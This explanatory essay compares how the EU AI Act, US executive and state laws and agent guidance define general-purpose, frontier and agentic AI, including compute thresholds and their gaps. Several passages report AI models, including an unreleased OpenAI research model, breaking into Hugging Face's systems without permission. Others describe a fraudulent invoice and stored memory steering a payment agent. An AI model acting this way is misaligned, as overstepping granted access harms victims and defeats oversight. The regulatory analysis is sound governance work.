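Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many other products. *Recital 97*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that lawmakers wanted to base the definition on "key functional characteristics".

The Act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range, or how well a model must perform them. Translating from French and translating from German might be one task or two. "Significant generality" was not in the presidency's November definition, and the final text does not explain what it adds to a wide range of tasks. The only firm reference point is in Recital 98, according to which a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision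 (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts).

A general-purpose model enters the upper tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) establishes a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities.

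According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" can change, while the training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is fixed. A model that led the field at its release may later be ordinary and still exceed the threshold.

The provider's right to rebut the presumption is meant to deal with such cases. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations when the leading models use far more. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. It may attach benchmark results or forecasts showing that the model will not match the leading ones. The company bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The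 upper-tier duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. The company cannot rebut the presumption by showing that it has good safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with well-managed risks still poses those risks.

The Commission can also put a model in the upper tier when its compute is below the threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
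- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use;
- the types of input and output;
- results on benchmarks, including how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

The list contains no weights or passing score, so designation is closer to a standard, in Kaplow's sense, than to a rule. A designated provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

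### A number and a list of outputs

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Two weeks earlier the Commission adopted guidelines, which do not bind the courts but will guide its enforcement. It chose an indicative criterion with two parts because it considered a precise list of capabilities and tasks "not feasible". The model's training must have taken more than 10^23 operations, and the model must be able to generate language, as text or speech, or to generate images or video from text. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality, but one that developers can estimate fairly easily. The threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a lot of data, which is the kind of model recital 98 describes.

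In April 2025 the Commission proposed a draft threshold of 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It raised this to 10^23 after deciding that the smallest models among its reference examples were unrepresentative, because academics and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. While drafting, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, also considered capability benchmarks but found them "too immature" to classify models reliably, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that may be.

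A model that meets the criterion is still outside the definition if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The definition also covers broadly competent models that don't meet the criterion. The table uses the Commission's examples in all but the last two rows.

| Model | Training operations | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
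| Speech transcriber | 10^24 | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Music generator that sings lyrics | 10^24 | Yes, because lyrics are speech | No, too narrow |
| Chess player | 10^24 | No, wrong outputs | No |
| Weather model | 10^24 | No, wrong outputs | No |
| Small but broadly competent language model | 5 × 10^22 | No, too little compute | Yes, exceptionally |
| Model that designs DNA sequences | 10^25 | No, wrong outputs | Probably not |

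The speech transcriber example shows how the meaning of "general-purpose" changed. In 2022 the Council listed speech recognition as a general-purpose function because so many industries could use it. By 2025 the term referred to the number of things a model can do. The Commission also applies its own criterion loosely in one example. It says a model that increases the resolution of images meets the criterion because it can generate images, although the criterion mentions only images made from text. The model is still too narrow to count as general-purpose, so this doesn't change the result.

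A company can usually tell quickly whether its model is general-purpose. In hard cases the numerical threshold doesn't settle the question, so the company has to return to the wording of Article 3(63) and judge for itself what "narrow" means. The Commission's examples are easy because each model does a single job. A model trained for legal work that can also summarise, translate and draft emails would be much harder to classify.

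Another weakness is that a powerful but narrow model, such as the DNA model, falls outside both tiers even if it could help someone design a pathogen, because only general-purpose models can enter the upper tier. Generality is a poor guide to how much harm a model can do in a single field, though it reasonably indicates how many products will depend on the model.

### Who answers for a modified model

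The recruitment firm from the earlier example might train the language model further on old job applications. If every such change created a new model, thousands of firms would become providers. The Commission therefore treats a firm that modifies a model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24 operations.

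Often the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute. It must then use a third of the relevant legal threshold as its cutoff, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. These cutoffs are generally stricter than ones based on the true figure. If the developer of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations keeps that number secret, a modifier becomes a provider at about one ninetieth of the compute it could otherwise have used. A developer's secrecy can therefore create duties for its customers, though few firms use even the smaller amount of compute.

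The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. A more serious problem is that the test measures compute rather than the change in risk. Further training that stops a model from refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, yet it may change the risk more than a large and harmless update. The Commission could still rely on its general test of significant change. But its *General FAQ* says that firms become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third, and a firm that stayed below that threshold would have good reason to cite it.

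### The first months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

*Model access is a supply chain* (2026), by the software company Unless, describes letters sent in late August asking how providers prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. The Commission separately asked more than thirty companies about copyright because they had published no summary of their training data. In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

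These inquiries concern what providers did, not whether their models are general-purpose. The definition has caused little visible trouble for the best-known chatbots, unsurprisingly, since they exceed 10^23 operations by a wide margin. Trouble is more likely among the companies without a summary, some of which may believe that the Act does not cover them. The system also depends on providers to classify themselves. Uuk reports an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute.

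### Models that stay inside the company

The hardest question of scope so far is whether the Act covers models that a company never releases. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role", as Andrš (2026) recounts in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. She argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act, and that the question matters more because developers use AI heavily to build its successors.

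Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". But the Commission counts using a model for internal processes as placing it on the market if those processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect the rights of people in the EU. This follows recital 97, which exempts purely internal use only when neither condition applies.

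OpenAI could say that its model was doing research, that no customer's service depended on it, and that an unplanned break-in is not an "internal process". The Commission could answer that building the next product is essential to an AI company's business, and that an intrusion affects the people whose data the victim holds. It could add that "before" makes little sense for a model the company never intends to sell. Neither reading is clearly wrong.

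The Commission's guidelines on a model's lifecycle may offer a better argument. Under them, a model's lifecycle starts with the large training run that gives it its general abilities and includes everything the same provider later develops from that run. If an internal research model comes from the same run as a product on sale in the EU, the two are legally one model, and the duties extend to the internal version. The Commission cites distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, as a reason for this broad view. A company that sells only a distilled model might therefore bring the unreleased larger model under the Act. Whether the Act covers a model from a separate run that led to no commercial product would still depend on the disputed wording about internal processes.

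The same broad view can also help developers. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a provider could argue that a new version built from an old training run also gets the extra time.

Whether the Commission hears about accidents depends on whether the Act covers internal models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

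### Changing the thresholds

Article 51 still sets the presumption at 10^25 operations. Under its third paragraph, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for instance after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission describes this as a power in its guidelines, but says in its FAQ that it "must" adjust the number when necessary. Under either description, the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

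The Commission can change the 10^23 threshold by rewriting its own guidelines, as it did when it replaced 10^22 with 10^23 between April and July 2025. Changing the 10^25 threshold is harder because it requires a delegated act, which either Parliament or the Council can block.

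## Defining "frontier" by a number in US law

In the EU, a compute figure creates only a presumption, which a company can contest. US lawmakers have made the figure part of the definition. In California and New York, a model is legally "frontier" only if its training took more than 10^26 operations, however well it performs.

### From a description to a count

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 brought a threshold of 10^26 training operations into US policy. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which it described mostly in words, as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Officials wanted reports while training was still under way, but companies could not reliably apply that description so early, because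 nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it exists. So until the Commerce Department worked out better technical conditions, companies had to report their training plans, protection against theft and safety test results for any model above that threshold.

No publicly known model had reached 10^26 at the time, so the order did not affect existing products. It also set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's current law has no separate threshold for biological models and covers only models designed for general use. It therefore would not cover a powerful model that designs DNA sequences, and the EU Act probably would not either. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but drafters of state bills had already copied the 10^26 threshold.

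### Six operations per parameter per token

Compute is a plausible stand-in for capability because of a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, a model's training loss, which measures its errors in predicting data, falls predictably as developers increase its size, its training data and the computation they spend. Developers can estimate that computation with a short formula:

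training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To predict one, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's upper threshold but less than a fifth of California's. To cross California's threshold with the same text, the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters.

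The formula counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token, which may be a small share of the total in a design called mixture of experts. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion per token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations. It therefore stays below both thresholds, despite being five times larger than the first model.

### The clause that tracked performance

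State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. His first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could be expected to perform about as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second, functional definition would have kept covering models of that ability as training became more efficient.

Critics of this clause argued that within a few years an ordinary start-up could build a model that matched the 2024 frontier, and that it could not be sure in advance how the model would score. The legislature deleted the clause and added a second condition, that training must cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. These changes gave developers more certainty, but the definition would no longer track the capability that worried the bill's supporters.

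The cost condition would also have become outdated as computing prices fell. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. That costs $139 million at $2 an hour but $97 million at $1.40, at which point the law would no longer have covered the model. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but it could have adjusted the $100 million threshold only for inflation.

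| Text | Which models or developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Report training plans, security and test results to the government |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million; also some costly fine-tuned versions | Keep the ability to shut the model down; commission audits; do not release it at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
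| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Over 10^26 operations, including later training; heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar to SB 53, with 72 hours to report incidents |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (2026) | Over 10^25 operations | Federal safety rules for frontier models |

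### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required companies that build large models to test whether those models could cause catastrophic harm (Myrow, 2024, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom's veto message is mostly about scope and does not discuss liability. He called it "key to the debate" whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and number of computations or on its actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting and imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system.

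Exactly a year after this message, Newsom signed SB 53, which also defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations and takes no account of where people use it. The definition therefore seems not to have been what sank SB 1047, although the message alone suggests it was. The duties had changed much more than the definition. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a means of shutting a model down, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue over harm. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report. Its drafters gave up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

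Newsom's objection to the definition may still have been sincere. A crude threshold does little damage if the companies it wrongly covers only have to publish some documents, but much more if they must hire auditors and face lawsuits. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents SB 53 as a transparency requirement for the largest companies, based on advice from experts Newsom had convened. SB 53's revenue test also spares smaller firms the heaviest duties. Even so, Newsom's objection disappeared when the duties became lighter, so it was mainly an objection to the duties. He had already raised that concern two weeks before the veto, when he warned of the bill's "chilling effect" on developers of open-source models.

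Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress also took the unusual step of intervening against the state bill.

Events later made the governor more willing to accept heavy duties, although nobody had found a better definition of "frontier". In September 2026, amid alarm over AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, he ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

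### What SB 53 counts, and for whom

SB 53 describes foundation models in much the same words that the European Parliament used in 2023, then uses a compute threshold to separate frontier models from the rest. The total includes compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, makes up a growing share of training, so a law that counted only the first run would soon have missed much of it.

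A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training its first frontier model. It must publish a report when it releases such a model, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Only a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting its affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and send summaries of its risk assessments to the state.

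The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used a different test, based on how much developers had spent on training. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the Act close to California's law. Illinois has since passed its own frontier law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

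Other definitions limit these laws besides the one that sets their scope. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the state said that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a frontier model is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under SB 1047, the test would have been whether a model had acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. That broader test might have covered the intrusion, whereas a lower compute threshold alone would not have. Wiener told Pho that the governor should have chosen the original bill. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

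### How a fixed number ages

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 ÷ 6^t after t years. The result depends heavily on the rate, which researchers can measure only roughly.

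| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 operations could be trained with less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. The clause that the legislature deleted from SB 1047 would still have covered that model.

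These figures probably exaggerate how fast small developers catch up. Many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In his invented example, mixture of experts makes training only 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 operations but four times more efficient at 10^25. A company just below California's threshold would get most of the benefit of such a method, while a university laboratory would get little.

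A fixed number can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, including some whose models are far behind the best. Lawmakers who want to regulate only the few most advanced developers have to raise the number as everyone trains with more compute. Those worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, have to lower it, because training a model with that ability takes less and less compute. The word "frontier" suggests the first aim, but SB 53 targets catastrophic risk, which fits the second better.

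This disagreement lay behind a dispute in Washington in autumn 2026 over a draft federal bill by Anthropic, which the press obtained in October. The bill set a threshold of 10^25. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its policy proposals in legislative form (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in a post that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

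Sacks repeated the argument on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the proposed threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations that Sacks associated with leading models. Four days later, Anthropic published information that made the gap look much smaller.

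### Frontier models below the frontier line

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said that outside estimates had typically been too high. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan added that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies also need it for experiments and for generating training data.

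Anthropic has an interest in this argument because, as 机器之心 notes, it had been asking lawmakers since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. But a lower threshold would also cover more of Anthropic's own models, so the disclosure is hard to dismiss as an attempt to avoid regulation. The disclosure does not show that Sacks was wrong about other companies, which may use far more compute for models of similar ability.

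The comparison with SB 53 depends on what Anthropic counted. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a clarification on social media established that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first run. California's count also includes this later training.

The two counts could still differ for a model built on an earlier one. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a first version, then 2 × 10^25 on further training for the second and another 2 × 10^25 for the third. If it restarts the count with each release, all three are below the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 counts the original run and later modifications together, so the third version has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. It is unclear whether Anthropic includes earlier training in its count, which matters because developers often continue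 training an existing model instead of starting again.

"Most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the statement is consistent with more than 10^26 operations for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. The figure he considers for Fable 5, about 3 × 10^26, is an outsider's guess. SB 53 does not require developers to publish their training compute, so the public cannot check which models the law covers.

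If Nesov is right, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer, because one frontier model is enough to qualify. It must keep its published framework, which has to cover only its frontier models, and protect whistleblowers. For Claude models below the threshold, however, it has no legal duty to publish a report at release, and SB 53 does not require it to report incidents involving them. Anthropic publishes safety information about its smaller models anyway, but it could stop without breaking this law.

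The gap is wider for a new company. SB 53 applies to anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so an established developer probably remains covered even if all its later models are more efficient. A newcomer that reached the frontier with 9 × 10^25 operations would have none of the duties the Act places on frontier developers, regardless of its revenue or its model's capabilities.

### Capability that the count misses

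A company might train a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then distil its outputs into a student that takes 5 × 10^24 and performs nearly as well on many tasks. SB 53 has no express rule for distillation. On a plain reading, the teacher's training does not count towards the student's total, because the student is a separate model. The teacher still makes the company a frontier developer, even if the company never releases it. But if another company trains a student on answers collected from a public service that runs the teacher, that company may fall outside the law altogether.

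New York's legislators had foreseen the problem. The RAISE Act, as they passed it in June 2025, also treated a model as frontier if a developer had distilled it from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. This provision works only when someone can prove where the distilled model's training data came from, which is difficult if the copying was secret.

Users can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer on each task. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that stop improving once they use more computation per task than they ever did in training from models that keep improving. He argues that dangerous capabilities are much harder to evaluate in models that keep improving, because a tester with a modest budget may never see what a richer user can get from the same model.

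The extra computation is tiny compared with training. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 200 billion parameters that writes a million tokens of reasoning uses about 4 × 10^17 operations. Training it took 1.8 × 10^25, about 45 million times as many. Adding the reasoning operations to the legal count would hardly change the total, even when they greatly improve what the model can do on a hard problem. It would also make little sense to move a model in and out of the law's scope according to how its customers use it.

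A developer might also split its training to stay below the threshold. Pausing a run and resuming it later does not work under SB 53, because the law adds the parts together, but training four separate models with 3 × 10^25 operations each might. A program could then send each request to the model best suited to it. Customers would have a single product that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, although none of its models reached the threshold. The four specialized models might be less capable, however, than one large model trained with the same total.

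SB 53 has another gap when companies split the training of a model. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. This protects a small firm that makes minor changes to someone else's frontier model. But if one company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the model qualifies as a frontier model while neither company qualifies as a frontier developer.

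No company is publicly known to have used any of these methods to avoid a US law. Developers distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and improve their algorithms because compute is expensive. The models Kaplan described are therefore poor evidence of gaming, though a law can miss its target just as badly when companies are only trying to save money.

### The case for keeping a number

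Compute thresholds still have advantages that are hard to replace. A developer can tell whether it is covered from two figures in its own plans before spending anything on training, without testing the finished model or asking a lawyer what "advanced" means. The threshold also exempts most of the industry, since very few companies can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations. In Kaplow's terms, it is a rule, and a particularly cheap one to follow.

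In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend such numbers as a first filter. Regulators would use compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then test their capabilities to decide what safeguards each one needs. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker replies that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so thresholds are likely to miss dangerous models.

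The filter argument is sound, but it supports a different law from California's and New York's. A first filter does little harm by catching too many models, because the second stage will release the harmless ones, but nobody examines the models it misses. Its threshold should therefore be low, and an official should be able to add models that fall below it, as the European Commission can. SB 53 sets a high threshold and gives no official that power, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations never reaches a second stage. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would catch more models, but it would also create the problem Sacks described unless small companies had lighter duties.

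### Who can change the number

Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Department replace the order's threshold, and SB 1047 would have given a state agency similar power from 2027. Under SB 53, only the legislature can change the definition, but California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance whether the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. All three considerations favour a count of operations over a test of capability.

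The procedure is slow for this technology. If the department bases its first recommendation on evidence from December 2026 and the legislature acts on it in the 2027 session, a new threshold would normally take effect in January 2028. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would by then have fallen by a factor of about seven. Lawmakers could write a yearly reduction into the statute, but they would have to choose a rate, and the table of efficiency gains shows how much the result depends on that choice. An agency could change the threshold faster, but companies would have less certainty and would lobby the agency instead.

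*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's system for years. Under recommendations announced in November, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and could order a dangerous model to be shut down, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The baseline standards would make it less important which side of the 10^26 threshold a model falls on. But the recommendations also include independent oversight of "powerful AI models", and legislators would have to define "powerful".

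## Regulating AI agents without a definition of "agentic"

Connecting a model to a company's email and bank accounts greatly increases the harm the model can do without changing its training compute. Governments have begun to write guidance for such systems, which they call AI agents or agentic AI, although neither term has a binding, widely accepted definition.

### What an agent adds to a model

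Suppose a furniture wholesaler in the EU buys access to a language model. By itself, the model takes in text and produces text. It can draft a reply to a supplier, but an employee has to send it. The wholesaler's programmers turn the model into an agent by adding:

- a goal, such as paying this month's supplier invoices;
- instructions on how to pursue it, such as never paying an invoice without a matching order;
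- tools, which are small programs that read the inbox, send emails and make bank transfers;
- permissions, which limit what each tool may do, such as transfers of up to €500 without an employee's approval;
- a loop, which is a program that keeps calling the model until the job is finished.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also lists instructions and tools as components, along with memory, which stores information for later use.

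The program first sends the model the goal, the instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as one that opens the unread emails. The program checks the permissions, runs the tool and adds the emails to the model's next input. The model then outputs a request to transfer €480 to the account number on an invoice. Since the amount is below €500, the program makes the transfer and sends the model the result. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the work is done or the program reaches its step limit.

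In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the user, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. For example, a wholesaler may set the goal for an agent that pays its invoices. If a fraudster then emails a convincing invoice with a new account number, the agent may pay it without any employee having decided to.

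An instruction to the agent is text that the model may fail to follow, but ordinary software enforces permissions, so the transfer tool can block a €600 transfer whatever the model produces.

### How official texts describe agents

Singapore's framework states that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent" and lists common features instead. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an agent system by its parts. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) says such a system has at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools to take discretionary actions. NIST treats "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as other names for these systems. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that some people use "agentic AI" only for more sophisticated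 combinations of several agents.

The table applies these descriptions, and four others that *Mind The Gap* quotes, to the wholesaler's system, which uses a single model.

| Source | What makes a system an agent, or agentic | The wholesaler's system |
|---|---|---|
| European Data Protection Supervisor | "Agentic AI" coordinates several communicating agents | An "AI agent", but not "agentic AI" |
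| European Commission report on the agentic AI landscape, 2025 | A multi-agent system in which each agent has a subtask | Out |
| New South Wales, 2025 | Pursues a goal and adapts continuously through learning | Doubtful, because the model does not learn in use |
| New Zealand, 2025 | Designs its own workflow and uses available tools | In |
| NIST, January 2026 | A generative model with software that gives it tools | In |
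| IMDA, January 2026 | Some independent planning and action over several steps | In |
| European Commission, online answer | Takes input from its environment and acts in ways that may affect it | In |

The Commission's online description is broad enough to cover a spam filter, which reads incoming messages and moves some to another folder. But the Commission's 2025 report excludes any system that uses only one model, even if it can empty a bank account.

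### Four errors in the definitions

The researchers Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego tested such definitions against the technology in *Mind The Gap*. They identified the features common to the documentation of six developers (Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta). They then compared eleven texts with those common features and found four recurring errors.

The most common problem is anthropomorphism. New South Wales writes that agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide", and the European Data Protection Supervisor warns that they might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data". Osmond and Jego reply that a language model predicts text, and that the developer's instructions, permissions and other controls strictly bound what an agent does. They conclude that regulators should inspect those controls instead of the machine's supposed judgement. This is good advice,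 because regulators can check a €500 limit much more easily than the quality of a model's reasoning. But Osmond and Jego overstate how strictly the controls bind agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had given them permission to access.

The European Data Protection Supervisor and the Commission's 2025 report make a different error, which *Mind The Gap* calls architectural conflation. They treat the number of agents as the defining feature, when the potential for harm depends on the loop and the tools. For example, one model that can change a live database is more dangerous than ten that only send each other messages.

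Some texts also describe agents as learning and remembering. In most deployed systems, the model is fixed, and "memory" is stored text that the program feeds back to it. Osmond and Jego fear that a law based on "learning" would require new assessments of systems that have not changed. But if the wholesaler's agent stores a fraudster's account number as a supplier's new details, it will pay the fraudster again next month, even though the model is the same. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats such "behavioral drift" as a compliance problem because it may be unclear when accumulated changes amount to a substantial modification under the AI Act. It concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift.

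The fourth error is to treat autonomy as a matter of degree.

The survey's evidence is uneven. Its eleven texts include an academic working paper and a bank's press release. It uses a 2020 framework for Singapore and a 2023 one for NIST. Neither was about agents, and both bodies had published newer texts more than two months before the survey. The benchmark comes from companies that any law on agents would regulate, and it has some of the faults it is meant to expose. Osmond and Jego's proposed definition uses human terms to describe a system that perceives and plans, and its condition of "minimal human intervention" is a matter of degree. It also requires an agent to operate "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, that would exclude agents with no guardrails, the kind a regulator would worry about most.

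### Structure or degree

The EU, the OECD and NIST all describe AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy. *Mind The Gap* calls this a fallacy. It argues that a chatbot becomes an agent when a programmer changes the system's structure by putting the chatbot in a loop with tools, not when people watch it less closely.

This change does make testing harder. A tester can compare a chatbot's answers with a list of good ones. But an agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps can follow almost ten million (5^10) different sequences of actions, without counting differences in what it writes in each email. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

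Among systems that have a loop, though, much of the risk depends on quantities, such as the number of steps between checks. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of an error, and errors are independent. If an employee checks the work every five steps, the chance of at least one error before the check is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. With the same structure but a check every fifty steps, the chance is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

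In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from the model's capability. IMDA cites their work for a four-level scale, which the table applies to the wholesaler's payments.

| Level of human involvement | What an employee does |
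|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Directs and approves every step |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves each payment and can take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only payments above €500 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit payments afterwards |

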